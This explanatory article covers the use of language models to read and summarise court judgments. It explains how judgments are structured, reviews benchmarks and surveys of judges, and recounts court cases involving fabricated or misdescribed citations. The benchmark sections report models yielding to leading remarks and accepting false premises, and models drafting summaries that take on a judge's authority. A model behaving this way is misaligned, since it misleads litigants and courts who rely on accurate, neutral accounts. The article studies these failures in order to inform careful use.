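# Using language models to read case law: errors, bias and the checks courts need

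## How lawyers read a judgment and how a language model processes one

Case law is the law that comes from court decisions. A court that decides a dispute usually gives a judgment (called an opinion in the United States), in which the judges set out the facts, the questions they had to decide, their decision and their reasons. In common-law jurisdictions, such as England, the United States and Hong Kong, later courts must follow some of those decisions, so lawyers read old judgments to find out what the law is now. Judges, lawyers and people without a lawyer now also use large language models to summarise judgments, which takes seconds. These models are trained on large amounts of text and produce an answer piece by piece from the text they receive. Summarising a judgment is harder than it looks because most of its many statements about the law are not binding.

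### The parts of a judgment

The appeal judgment below, *Hale v Dunmore Storage*, is invented and much shorter than a real one. The Court of Appeal of an imaginary country, Westmark, gave it in 2015.

| Paragraph | Text | Part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ms Hale kept furniture in a unit that she rented from Dunmore Storage. A Dunmore employee carelessly drilled through a pipe, and the water ruined the furniture. Her contract excluded liability for "damage by water". | Facts |
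| 2 | The trial judge held that those words covered the loss and dismissed her claim. She appeals. | Procedural history |
| 3 | Does the clause protect Dunmore against its own employee's negligence? | Issue |
| 4 | Mr Pell, for Dunmore, relied on Ms Hale's signature. A customer who signs a contract accepts its plain words. "Water" means water from any source. | A party's argument |
| 5 | A clause protects a company against its own negligence only if it does so in clear words. | Rule |
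| 6 | This clause does not mention negligence, and a customer would take it to deal with floods. It does not protect Dunmore. | Reasoning and holding |
| 7 | Had the clause mentioned negligence, we would have doubted whether it was fair to a private customer. | Dicta |
| 8 | We allow the appeal and return the case to the trial court to assess damages. | Disposition |
| 9 | Judge Orr, dissenting: The words are plain. I would dismiss the appeal. | Dissent |

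Law students learn to take judgments apart in much this way. Loyola Law's *Critical Reading and Case Briefing* (2026), a set of slides for students about to start law school, tells them to read a case more than once and for more than the gist. It also distinguishes the rule, the holding and the reasoning, which beginners confuse. In its example, a Mr Remming drove a car twenty feet through a parking lot before police blocked the way out. The rule is the general principle that, for theft, any carrying away is a "taking", however slight. The holding is the decision in this case, that the State had enough evidence that Mr Remming took the car. The reasoning connects the rule to the holding by explaining that twenty feet is still a carrying away.

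Lawyers also use "holding" more broadly, for the point of law that a court had to decide to reach its result, and a holding in this sense can bind later courts. The holding in *Hale*, read narrowly, is that one clause does not protect one company, but it can also be read more broadly to mean that a clause silent on negligence gives no protection against it. Later courts often argue about how broadly to read an earlier decision, so even experts can disagree about what a case "held".

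Dicta are remarks that the court did not need for its result, and they do not bind. A rough test is to strike out the sentence and see whether the result still stands. Ms Hale would still win without paragraph 7, but without paragraph 5 the court would have no reason to prefer her reading of the clause to Dunmore's. Lawyers will quote the remark about fairness, and a later court may find it persuasive, but no judge has to follow it. The dissent does not bind either. The disposition is only the order, so it shows who won the appeal but not why.

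The word "held" appears once in this judgment, in paragraph 2, where it introduces the trial judge's view, which the appeal court went on to reject. Paragraph 4 is easier to misread. Its first sentence names Mr Pell, but the next two have no attribution, and "A customer who signs a contract accepts its plain words" looks like a statement of law by the court. A trained reader understands that these sentences still give Mr Pell's position and that the court returns to its own view only in paragraph 5.

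*HKJudge* (Xuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorted about 290,000 sentences from Hong Kong criminal judgments by function. One difficulty was that a party's argument and a judge's reasoning can use similar words, so telling them apart tends to depend on who is speaking. Appeal judgments also contain the lower court's facts, reasoning and results, which the annotators gave a separate label.

### Which decisions bind

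After finding the holding, a lawyer asks whether it binds the court that will hear the new case. That depends on facts mostly outside the text. *Which Court Is Binding?* (Wayne, 2025), a handout for Georgetown law students, gives the American rule that a court must follow the decisions of higher courts that cover its location. A federal trial court in North Carolina must follow the Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit and the US Supreme Court, but decisions of the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio, are only persuasive there. State courts form separate systems. Decisions of federal trial and appeal courts do not bind them, even in the same territory, but US Supreme Court decisions on federal law do.

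A court's name is a poor guide to its rank. Wayne points out that Virginia's Court of Appeals is an intermediate court, while New York's is the highest in the state. Rank can also vary within one court. Panels of three judges hear most federal appeals, but a decision by the full court ("en banc") binds later panels.

A judgment's date matters because later decisions can change the rule. A court usually follows its own earlier decisions but can depart from them for a good reason beyond mere disagreement. It must follow the decisions of a higher court. A trial judge in Westmark must follow *Hale* today only if neither the country's Supreme Court nor its legislature has since changed the rule, which the nine paragraphs cannot show. To find out, a lawyer would look the case up in a citator, a service that records how later courts have treated each decision.

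### How a model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. In training, a program feeds it a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next token with the actual next token, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual token more likely. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers and ratings of answers, so that it responds usefully to questions. To answer, the model uses all the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next token, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. Many recent models generate long intermediate working before the answer.

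A language model can still draw legal distinctions this way, because tracking who is speaking makes it easier to predict how a judgment continues. Large models often track this correctly. But they have no separate step in which they must label each sentence as argument, holding or dicta and record the label for someone to inspect. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), written for judges in England and Wales, warns that public chatbots do not answer from authoritative databases and that the most likely combination of words is not necessarily the most accurate answer.

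One summary of *Hale* reads, "The court confirmed that a customer who signs a storage contract accepts its plain words." Another reads, "The court decided that a clause excluding damage by water did not cover the company's own negligence." Both sound like a lawyer's work, but the first presents the losing argument as the decision. Fluent legal prose from a person is at least weak evidence of legal knowledge, because people tend to acquire the two together. A model can produce the same prose even when it has mistaken a losing argument for the decision.

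The English High Court warned in *Ayinde v Haringey, Al-Haroun v Qatar* (2025), a ruling on lawyers' actual or suspected use of AI, that coherent and plausible AI responses "may turn out to be entirely incorrect". A serious error can be as small as one word. In one document before the court, a barrister had written that a section of the Housing Act 1996 "requires" a local authority to house an applicant during a review, but the section provides that the authority "may" do so. People also make this mistake without AI, and it is just as hard to spot in a fluent sentence whether a person or a language model wrote it.

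In retrieval-augmented generation, or retrieval for short, a search program looks through a database of judgments for passages that share words with the user's question or resemble it in meaning. It adds the best matches to the model's input, and the model generates an answer from them. Retrieval can supply decisions made after the model was trained, and it gives the reader a source to open, but it does not replace reading the judgment. The databases commonly store judgments in short pieces, and a piece that begins at the second sentence of paragraph 4 would not include Mr Pell's name. The search may also return *Hale* and miss the later decision that overruled it.

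### Precision, recall and F1

Since style reveals so little, researchers compare a model's answers with reference labels, the answers that legal experts have agreed on. Suppose experts mark 20 of a judgment's 100 sentences as a party's argument. A model marks 16, and 12 of those match the experts' labels.

- Precision is the share of the model's positive labels that are right: 12 ÷ 16 = 0.75.
- Recall is the share of the true positives that the model finds: 12 ÷ 20 = 0.60.
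- The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two: 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 ÷ (0.75 + 0.60) ≈ 0.67.

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is low when either one is low. If a model marked all 100 sentences as argument when only 20 were, its recall would be 1 and its precision 0.20. The ordinary average of the two would be 0.60, but F1 would be 0.33. Plain accuracy, the share of all labels that are right, can also make a poor model look good. A model that never marked a sentence as argument would still be right on 80 of the 100. When a test has several labels, researchers often report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each label, so that a rare label counts as much as a common one.

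A program that finds the facts in a judgment may need high recall or high precision, depending on how the facts will be used. Sheth, Spanakis and van Dijck (2026), in *It Depends on the Task*, had legal experts label 8,391 sentences from 100 Dutch judgments. They suggest that a summary of the facts needs high recall, because leaving out a fact does more harm than including an irrelevant sentence. A system that uses the facts to look up the relevant statute needs high precision, because a sentence of the judge's reasoning included by mistake can reveal the answer. Improving one measure can lower the other. When the researchers gave one of their fact-finding programs information about section headings, its precision rose from 0.77 to 0.89 and its recall fell from 0.67 to 0.58.

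In those Dutch judgments, the function often changed from one sentence to the next, and the parties' positions and procedural steps were the hardest category to find. The best F1 for that category was 0.63, even with irrelevant sentences already removed, compared with 0.93 for the court's final ruling. The best programs were small Dutch language models that classified each sentence on its own. Nobody could label the unattributed sentences in paragraph 4 of *Hale* by reading each one alone, so the result is better evidence of how much context matters than of what a large model can do with a whole judgment. Sheth and colleagues also tried three small general chat models from 2024 and 2025, which did worse.

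Larger models did better on a different test in Hong Kong. With no special training, Claude Opus 4 chose the same label as the experts for 77% of sentences, using the 26 labels of Xuan and colleagues. Its macro-F1 was 0.72, the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's, and GPT-4 scored 0.71. Human annotators had to exceed 80% accuracy before the researchers accepted their work. Some labels differ only slightly, and even trained annotators struggled to tell an admission from an assertion, so not every error would mislead a reader. All three models have newer successors.

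A good score covers only the distinctions that the test contains. LegalBench, a collection of legal tests for language models, includes a task with 367 paragraphs from US appeal courts. According to *Thomson* (2026), the model sorts them into facts, procedural history, issue, rule, analysis, conclusion and decree. There is no separate category for a party's argument, dicta or a dissent.

### Why training text is uneven

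A model's reliability also varies by court, because the amount and quality of the text it learned from differ between courts. Some courts publish every judgment online, while others publish few. Copies of the same judgment can also differ in quality. Xuan and colleagues found that one public database in Hong Kong lacked some judgments and stored older ones from the magistrates' courts as scanned images, which software often misreads. They took those texts from the judiciary's website instead. Language also affects reliability. According to Sheth and colleagues, most language models built for law have learned mainly from English text.

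The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary cautions that what chatbots say about the law is often based heavily on American and historic material. More has been written about old law than about new law. If courts and textbooks repeated a rule for forty years and a supreme court abolished it last spring, nearly all the text on the subject states the abolished rule, and the training data of a model trained before that decision contains no text reporting the change.

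*Place Matters* (2025) tested for such differences by giving models the same legal scenarios with the location set to Los Angeles, London or Sydney. The researchers used only English-speaking cities to limit the number of variables, and suspected that the differences would be larger for languages with less text. Usage also varies by region within a language. Corbo (2026), in *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents*, recounts how an American judge asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "toboggan" and was given only the sled, though in some regions the word also means a knitted cap.

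### Two ways of lacking legal expertise

A model has not had a lawyer's education or supervised practice, and it has no licence or professional duties. A lawyer's duties matter as much as their knowledge. The High Court ruled that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources, just as they must answer for a trainee's work. English solicitors must also draw the court's attention to cases they know of that are likely to affect the outcome. Unlike a model, a lawyer who puts false material before a court risks a costs order, referral to a regulator or, at worst, prosecution.

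The person reading the output may also lack expertise. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary observes that people who represent themselves rarely have the skills to verify what a chatbot tells them about the law, and that this may be the only advice some of them get. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites research showing that they also describe their problems in everyday terms or through popular misconceptions. The paper argues that the most likely bad outcome, and the most worrying, is that the model bases its answer on the mistaken premise. It presents this as a plausible expectation and gives no measured rate.

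Someone in Ms Hale's position might write, "I signed the contract, so I know I can't claim. How do I ask for a goodwill payment?" A lawyer would ask about the pipe, but a model that accepts the premise will draft a courteous letter and never raise the claim she could win.

The two weaknesses compound, as some invented figures show. Suppose a model errs in 10% of its answers to well-framed questions, and a lawyer catches nine errors in ten. Then 1% of the answers mislead. Now suppose a layperson's mistaken premises raise the error rate to 20%, and the layperson catches one error in ten. Then 18% of the answers mislead. The error rate has doubled, but eighteen times as many errors go unnoticed, because the layperson both prompts more errors and catches fewer of them.

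## Choosing which reading tasks to give a model

Some errors in a model's output are easy to see, but others can't be found by reading the output alone, so a court or law firm choosing tasks for a model needs to know which kind each task tends to produce.

### What judges use AI for

For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), Jaitley, Linna and colleagues emailed a survey in December 2025 to a random sample of 502 judges drawn from 1,738 US federal judges. Of the 112 who answered, more than 60% had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% used one weekly or daily, and 38.4% had never used one.

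Legal research was the most common use of AI, reported by 30.0% of judges. Another 15.5% used AI to review documents, for example by searching them or asking questions about them. Few used it to inform decisions (4.5%), make decisions (1.8%) or draft documents filed in cases (1.8%). More judges (39.8%) said their clerks and other staff used AI for research. Judges also preferred tools attached to a legal database, with 38.4% having used Westlaw's AI research tools and 28.6% ChatGPT.

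Training and rules lagged behind this use. About 61% of judges said their court administration had offered no AI training or that they were unsure whether it had. Roughly three in four of those who remembered an offer attended the training. A third of judges allowed AI in their chambers, a fifth formally prohibited it, and 24.1% had no official policy.

These percentages are rough. The researchers give a margin of error of 9 percentage points, which accounts for random sampling error but not for the 390 judges who did not reply. If none of those 390 had ever used AI at work, the true share of users in the sample would be 14%, and if all of them had, it would be 91%. Neither extreme is likely, but judges with strong views on AI may well have been more inclined to reply. Only six appeal judges replied, too few to represent their colleagues. The 51% who ticked "I don't use AI in my work" included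 fifteen judges who had just reported using a tool, and some judges did not know what their clerks did.

Outsiders can seldom fill that gap by reading judgments. Only 5.5% of Brazilian judges systematically disclose their use of AI, according to National Council of Justice figures reported in *Uso de IA por juízes dispara, mas falta de transparência é lacuna* (Motta, 2026).

The American judges described errors that are much easier to catch in some cases than in others. One judge's clerk asked an AI tool for a legal memo, and ten of the eleven cases it cited were fake, which anyone can discover by looking them up. Another judge had heard of a transcript summary that included a witness who never testified. A third worried about glossing over some nuance that they would have noticed by doing the work themselves, an omission that can't be found by looking up what the model wrote.

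### A test built from court tasks

In *TriBench-Ko* (May 2026), researchers at Seoul National University and the telecoms company KT tested 13 models for both kinds of error. Drawing partly on the American survey, they chose four tasks: summarising a judgment, picking relevant precedents from a list, identifying the legal issues in a dispute, and matching evidence to the claim it is meant to prove.

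The test has 1,414 items. In each one, the model receives a text, such as a judgment or the facts of a case, and a statement about it, and answers yes or no. One annotator wrote the statements from real Korean decisions, and three attorneys reviewed them. The group discarded any item it could not agree on. But the attorneys saw the proposed answers while reviewing, which is a weaker check than having them label the items independently.

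The researchers designed the items around eight risks. The table gives the scores of GPT-5.4, the best model overall.

| Risk | How the researchers tested for it | GPT-5.4's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Invented content | Added a case, statute or fact that does not exist or does not apply, in authentic-looking form | 0.933 |
| Omission | Removed one or more legally necessary points from a correct answer | 0.533 |
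| Misapplied statute | Used a provision that does not fit, such as a criminal one in a civil dispute | 0.822 |
| Demographic bias | Changed only a legally irrelevant trait of a party, such as gender | 0.845 |
| Overcompliance | Asked the question with and without a leading remark | 0.830 |
| Prompt sensitivity | Asked the same question in two wordings | 0.923 |
| Nondeterminism | Sent the identical prompt five times | 0.920 |
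| Adjudicative overreach | Wrote the statement as if its author had a judge's authority | 0.877 |

The F1 here is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no" answers. When about half the statements are true, random guessing scores around 0.5, and a model that always answers yes scores about 0.33. One Korean model, A.X-3.1-Light, answered yes every time.

The researchers also calculated a strict score for items with two versions or five repeats. A model passes an item only if all its answers to it are right. This suits court work because a judge will usually ask only once and can't tell whether that answer is one of the wrong ones. GPT-5.4 averaged 92.1% correct on the repeated items and passed 91.2% of them under the strict rule. The figures are close because when it got an item wrong, it nearly always got it wrong all five times, so asking again would have exposed very few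 of its errors.

### Omissions and missed precedents

GPT-5.4 scored 0.933 on rejecting invented content but only 0.533 on omission, barely better than guessing. The average omission score for all 13 models was 0.450, and the highest was 0.614, from the Korean model kt-midm-2.0-base. That model's lead over GPT-5.4 could be chance, since the omission scores rest on 180 statements from only 36 source items. Chance cannot plausibly explain the gap between GPT-5.4's two scores, and neither can a tendency to agree, because GPT-5.4 answered yes to about half of all statements.

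Leading remarks also hurt performance. The average overcompliance score was 0.645 on items that opened with questions such as whether the lower court's judgment was not more persuasive.

The models did worst on omission in choosing precedents, with an average F1 of 0.293. Their accuracy averaged 33%, while a program that always gave the more common answer would have scored 76%. Models that guessed at random would score about 50% on yes-or-no questions, so these models must have shared some tendency that led them to the wrong answer. They probably checked only the cases on the list. If a list contains three relevant precedents and lacks a fourth, checking those three won't reveal the omission.

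This part of the test is small (50 statements) and somewhat artificial. The models saw a short extract from each candidate case, whereas a lawyer would open the case itself. The researchers counted a precedent as relevant if the original court had cited it, although courts do not cite every relevant case. The models also chose from a list that a search program had already produced, so the result does not measure how well they search a database themselves.

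A missed precedent can still change the outcome of a case. Suppose a trial judge in Westmark has to rule on a clause like the one in Ms Hale's storage contract and asks a model for the leading decisions. The model lists four genuine, relevant cases but omits *Hale v Dunmore Storage*, and the judge can't tell from the list that a case is missing. The judge could read all four carefully and still rule against a customer whom a binding decision protects.

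### A summary with the right result and missing reasons

The test pairs a 2002 Korean Supreme Court decision with several different summaries. The plaintiff, who had signed a mortgage contract, had a low IQ since childhood and no formal schooling, and lived with his family's help. The Supreme Court held that the contract was void because he lacked the mental capacity to make it. It rejected the lower court's reasoning and sent the case back.

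Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, accepted a summary with the correct conclusion that the contract was void for lack of capacity. The summary left out the lower court's reasoning, the Supreme Court's answer to it, the evidence behind the finding of incapacity, and the point that the plaintiff's court filing was still valid.

A lawyer would need the reasons the summary left out as soon as the next case arrived. Suppose a bank argues that a different customer must have understood her loan because she came to the branch and signed the papers herself. Her lawyer needs the Supreme Court's explanation of why appearing in person and signing did not prove that the plaintiff understood the transaction. From the summary, the lawyer would learn only that one man's contract was void, and would not know that the court had dealt with the bank's argument.

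A second summary of the same decision falsely stated that the Supreme Court had upheld the lower court and had reduced capacity to a fixed IQ threshold. Anyone who read the last lines of the judgment would catch the first error. The paper illustrates the risk with A.X-3.1-Light, which accepted the summary. But that model accepted everything, so its answer is no evidence of how it read the case.

### Objections to the test

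The omission scores may make the models look worse than they are. In the published sample prompts, the model has to decide whether a statement is "appropriate" or a summary is "accurate". The summary of the mental-capacity case was accurate in what it included. A careful person asked only that question might also have answered yes, but might have noticed the omission if asked, "Does this leave out anything a lawyer would need?"

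The researchers also capped each answer at 64 tokens and told the models to reply with a single word, so no model could write out the points of a judgment and check them one by one. Only three of the 13 models were commercial, all from OpenAI, and GPT-5.4 now has successors. The test included no Claude or Gemini model. Seven of the other ten models had roughly 8 to 12 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), which is small by current standards.

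Research on medical notes suggests that better wording and more room for reasoning would help only in part. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (August 2026) tested models as checkers of AI-written notes of medical consultations. The models were much better at confirming that a fact was present than at noticing that one was absent. Rewording the instructions, taking a vote among several answers and searching automatically for a better prompt all failed to make detection of absent facts usable. More room for reasoning improved detection, but the models were still better at confirming that facts were present.

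Asking many questions about what was present, instead of one about what was missing, did work. A program listed the facts in the consultation and checked whether the note contained each one. For *Hale*, that means replacing "Is this summary complete?" with questions such as "Does it state that the clause did not mention negligence?" But if a model draws up the list and leaves out a reason, the check will pass a summary that leaves out the same reason. A lawyer can write the list instead, but only after reading the judgment, which takes up most of the time saved by using a model.

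The biggest limit of *TriBench-Ko* is that the models never wrote a summary. A model could miss omissions in someone else's summary without leaving things out of its own, or the reverse. The omission scores are direct evidence against the common shortcut of pasting in a summary and asking a model whether it is all right, but judging summaries that models write requires other evidence.

### Summaries that models write themselves

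Elaraby and Litman (2025), in *ARC*, had eight small open models summarise Canadian judgments from a collection of 1,049. Legal annotators had already marked the sentences that gave the issues, reasons and conclusions. These sentences made up less than 8% of the judgments' text but about two-thirds of the experts' summaries. A program split the marked sentences into single facts, and another model checked whether each fact was present, missing or wrong in the new summary.

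The three best models, all from the Qwen 2.5 family, left out between 28% and 36% of the key facts, depending on the model, the sample of cases and the checker. They misstated only 2% to 4%. The experts' own summaries covered about 98% of the same facts, and the researchers asked the models for summaries of the same length, so length did not cause the omissions.

The models kept conclusions better than issues or reasons, as did the summary of the mental-capacity case. They also drew mostly on the beginning and end of a judgment, which is a problem because courts often use the middle to explain why the losing side's best argument fails.

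The checking model's scores agreed only moderately with lawyers' ratings (a correlation of about 0.6, where 1 would be perfect). The lawyers did not fully agree with each other either. When two experts rated how well summaries covered the important arguments, their weighted Cohen's kappa was 0.46 (kappa measures agreement after allowing for chance). Another competent lawyer would therefore also have left out some of the "missing" facts, though probably not as many as a third of them.

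A stronger model had similar trouble with a different kind of summary. *Gavel* (2026) compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's summaries of long legal cases with a checklist of 26 items. The model scored 0.97 on the filing date and 0.80 on the judge's name, but its median score across the items was 0.43. On the three items about settlements it scored 0.12, 0.11 and 0.00. The summaries gave too little detail far more often than too much. The model did well on items with a single value in one place, such as the filing date, but badly on items that can have many parts, such as the terms of a settlement.

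Neither study tested the leading models of late 2026, which may omit less. But both studies' results are consistent with those of *TriBench-Ko*, and neither used its yes-or-no format. One practical response is to show human checkers where gaps are likely. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) does this for summaries of pretrial witness testimony, flagging possible omissions and unsupported claims for a person to verify.

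### The line between assisting and deciding

The last risk in the Korean test is adjudicative overreach, in which a model makes a determination that belongs to the judge. Many courts' rules reserve such determinations for judges. A model can still assist by supplying facts, law or an account of the evidence for a judge to use. The researchers wrote false statements in language that assumes a judge's authority, such as "the court finds that the facts are established", and kept the legal content plausible so that only the role was wrong.

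Newer models did fairly well. Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.882 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.877, against 0.664 for the older GPT-4o. In the mental-capacity case, the Supreme Court treated the contract as void, meaning that it never had any legal effect. GPT-4o accepted a summary that included the opinion that it would have been more balanced to treat the contract as voidable, meaning that it stands until someone entitled to do so sets it aside. The summary should only have described the court's view of the law.

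These scores measure whether a model recognises overstepping in a statement's wording, but a summary can influence a decision without any such wording. If it sets out the lower court's reasons in full and omits the Supreme Court's reply, a judge who relies on it may lean towards the wrong result, even though every sentence is true and neutral in tone. One of the American judges let clerks use AI for research but not to reason or write, because "we make the decision". That rule keeps the model away from the draft, but it does not help if the research has already left out the case that should have decided the matter.

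Decisions that a model writes in full are even harder to check. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, which includes writing a judgment. The models could consult many precedents, while human candidates worked from memory. At first glance, even the exam jury thought the judgments looked legally valid, but every model received zero points for its use of legal provisions.

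### Ranking the tasks

The table below lists tasks from safest to least safe to give a model. None of these studies measured harm, so the order is a judgement based on how errors were found and what would happen if they were missed.

| Task | How a reader could see an error | Harm if nobody sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a date, name or passage in an open document | By looking at the passage | Usually small |
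| Suggesting cases to add to a lawyer's own search | By opening each case | Small, because the lawyer's search still stands |
| Preparing a chronology with page references | By opening each page, though a missing event will not show | Moderate, and serious if the event matters |
| Summarising judgments to decide which to read | By reading the ones set aside, which people rarely do | Moderate to high |
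| Summarising a judgment in place of reading it | Only by reading it after all | High: the court may misapply the decision |
| Listing all the relevant precedents | Only by a separate search | High: the court may overlook binding law |
| Drafting the reasons or proposing the result | By redoing the legal analysis | Highest: a person may lose a case they should win |

A person without legal training should treat most of these tasks as if they were lower in the table, because opening a case is a good check only for someone who can tell whether the case is relevant.

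Legal research, the judges' most common use of AI, could belong in either the second row or the sixth. Several judges in the survey let their clerks use AI only as a starting point, which places it in the second. If a clerk gets a plausible list and stops looking, it belongs in the sixth, even though the list looks the same in both cases.

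## Checking that cited cases exist and say what is claimed

A clerk who gets a list of cases from a model has to use other sources to check whether each case exists and whether it supports the point it is cited for.

American lawyers cite cases in a compact form, such as *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg LLC*, 217 F.R.D. 309, 322 (S.D.N.Y. 2003). The judgment starts on page 309 of volume 217 of the series Federal Rules Decisions, and the relevant passage is on page 322. The brackets give the court and the year. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) reproduces an error from a real court filing. The filing cited this case correctly but quoted words about lawyers' duties that appear nowhere in the judgment.

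### Four errors and how to find them

The table lists four citation errors, from easiest to hardest to detect. The examples misuse *Hale v Dunmore Storage*, the invented case about water damage.

| Error | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| A case that does not exist | "*Marsh v Dunmore Storage* (2017) followed *Hale*." | Look up the name and citation together in a reliable database |
| An invented quotation from a real case | "As the court put it in *Hale*, 'a storage company insures what it stores'." | Search the judgment for the exact words, then see whose words they are |
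| A real case with its outcome misstated | "In *Hale*, the Court of Appeal dismissed the customer's appeal." | Read the disposition |
| A real case cited for a point it does not support | "*Hale* decided that a clause excluding liability for negligence is unfair to private customers." | Read the judgment and ask whether the court decided this |

Invented cases and quotations are fabricated authority. A real case is misdescribed authority when the writer misstates its outcome or cites it for a point it does not support.

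A database lookup shows only whether a case with that name and citation exists. *Hale* exists in Westmark, so it passes the lookup even if a brief misquotes or misdescribes it. A text search will expose an invented quotation, but a genuine quotation can still mislead. For example, "The words are plain" appears in *Hale*, but it comes from Judge Orr's dissent rather than the court's opinion.

The unsupported point in the last row is the hardest to catch because paragraph 7 of *Hale* does discuss negligence clauses and fairness. A reader has to notice that the judges expressed only a doubt, about a clause that Ms Hale's contract did not contain. Even a case that passes all four checks may no longer be good law, and a reader needs a citator to find out.

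Lookups can also accept a false citation or reject a genuine one. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gives the example of a model that cited "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348". The case at that volume and page is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* Anyone who searched only for the numbers would have found a real case and might have stopped checking.

A real source can also be missing from the database. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) checked the legal references in the same text against two versions of one national registry, built ten weeks apart. The measured rate of invented references was 15–21% with one version and 0.1–1.1% with the other, so most of the references that seemed invented were real but missing from the registry. A failed lookup is a reason to try a second source before accusing anyone. In *Ayinde*, the English High Court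 listed several sources that lawyers can use, including the National Archives' database of judgments, the official Law Reports and the databases of reputable legal publishers.

### False claims about real cases

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge imposed a $5,000 penalty after two lawyers filed a brief with citations that ChatGPT had invented. Looking up each citation can catch most errors of this kind, but it would have caught none of the errors that led to a reprimand in *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), decided by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina.

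Derence Fivehouse had sued over a change to the medication covered by the US military's health programme. He asked the court to add documents to the administrative record, the file the agency had before it when it made its decision. In December 2025, Rudy Renfer, then a lawyer for the federal government, filed a brief opposing his request. The faulty citations were all to real decisions of the Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit, which bind that trial court.

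The brief quoted *Ohio Valley* almost correctly. The Fourth Circuit had written that review of an agency's action is "typically limited" to the record, but the brief dropped "typically". The omission mattered because the passage goes on to explain why courts have been willing to look outside the record in environmental cases.

The brief cited *Dow AgroSciences* for another quotation, which denied that there was a "broad right of discovery", but the quotation appears nowhere in that case. The brief also wrongly claimed that the Fourth Circuit, in that case, had affirmed a refusal to consider outside evidence. The question there was whether a trial court could review a particular agency opinion at all.

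The brief cited pages 295 and 296 of *Sierra Club* for the point that a plaintiff cannot add material merely because it would be helpful. The opinion ends on page 295 and does not contain that point. A page number outside the judgment is a warning sign that anyone can spot without legal training.

Mr Fivehouse found the errors and set them out in his reply, and the judge confirmed them. Mr Renfer first called them clerical and said he had filed an unfinished draft. He did not admit using AI until a hearing in March 2026, after the judge began taking him through the false statements. He testified that he had saved another document over his draft, "panicked" and used AI to catch up. The judge did not believe this account, because more than a week had remained before the deadline. The judge publicly reprimanded Mr Renfer but did not fine him, because he had already lost his job.

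Yet the North Carolina court also found that the brief's legal contentions were valid, so an experienced reader who checked only whether the law sounded right would have had little reason to open the cases. After the errors came to light, the head of Mr Renfer's office told staff to "personally verify each quote or proposition with your eyes".

In an English case, a false citation was also attached to largely sound law, but the court did not explain how the citation arose, so the case is not evidence of an AI error. The claimant, a boy referred to as LYC, was charged with an offence allegedly committed when he was 11 (MacDonald, 2026, *LYC v The Director of Public Prosecutions (anonymity order)*). He challenged a decision to continue the prosecution, made by the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which brings most criminal cases in England and Wales. *CPS puts another fictitious case before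 High Court* (Rose, 2026) reports that the written record of that decision referred three times to a 2024 case, *R v J*, that does not exist.

The senior prosecutor who compiled the record then said in a witness statement that she had meant *R v JTB*, a real House of Lords decision from 2009. The boy's lawyers replied that the principles in the record were not in that case either. If they were right, the correction had replaced a fabricated case with a real one that was misdescribed. Looking up *R v J* was enough to show that it did not exist, but someone had to read *R v JTB* to check whether it contained those principles.

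The judges called the matter "unsatisfactory" but said it made no difference to the outcome, which depended on whether the principles were wrong in law. The boy's barrister accepted that several were uncontroversial, and the judges rejected her criticisms of the others.

AI caused the false citations in an earlier CPS case. Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court* describes an extradition appeal in which the CPS's written grounds cited two nonexistent authorities. A junior barrister's document repeated them, and nobody noticed that they did not exist when the court decided whether to let the appeal proceed. The same barrister later questioned them internally, shortly before the other side did. Later writers may copy a false citation from an existing document because they assume somebody has already checked it.

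### What incident trackers count

Several researchers and lawyers keep public lists of such cases. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), published in October, cites one tracker with 2,203 court matters involving AI errors. Of these, 1,264 date from 2026, more than from all earlier years combined. The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a British list, which reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases at the end of October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

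These lists count only detected errors. An error usually appears on one only if an opponent or judge checks the citation, somebody makes the result public, and the keeper of the list finds it. If Mr Fivehouse had not checked the government's brief, its errors might never have reached a list. The lists probably underrepresent misdescribed cases, because finding them takes much more reading than checking that a case exists.

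A researcher can't turn a count of bad filings into an error rate without knowing how many filings used AI and what share of the bad ones anyone noticed. Suppose a tracker lists 2,000 bad filings. If lawyers and litigants used AI for a million filings and courts caught every bad one, the error rate would be 0.2%. If they used it for 200,000 filings and courts caught one bad filing in ten, the rate would be 10%.

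The growth in the count is just as hard to interpret. AI may be producing more errors because more people use it, even if each answer has become more reliable. Courts and opponents may also be checking more often, now that they know what to look for. To measure how often these errors occur, researchers have to give models questions and check every answer.

### Error rates in 2023 and 2024

*Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) was the first large test. It asked four models, without a search tool, about random samples of real US federal cases. On questions whose answers the researchers could verify, GPT-4 was wrong 58% of the time and Llama 2, the worst of the four, 88%. These models are now obsolete, but the pattern of their errors is still useful. The table shows GPT-4's error rates by level of court.

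| Question about a real case | Supreme Court | Courts of appeals | Trial courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which court decided it? | 0% | 49% | 83% |
| Who wrote the opinion? | 80% | 95% | 92% |
| Did the court affirm or reverse? | 40% | 49% | Not asked |
| What was the central holding? | At least 60% | At least 83% | At least 77% |

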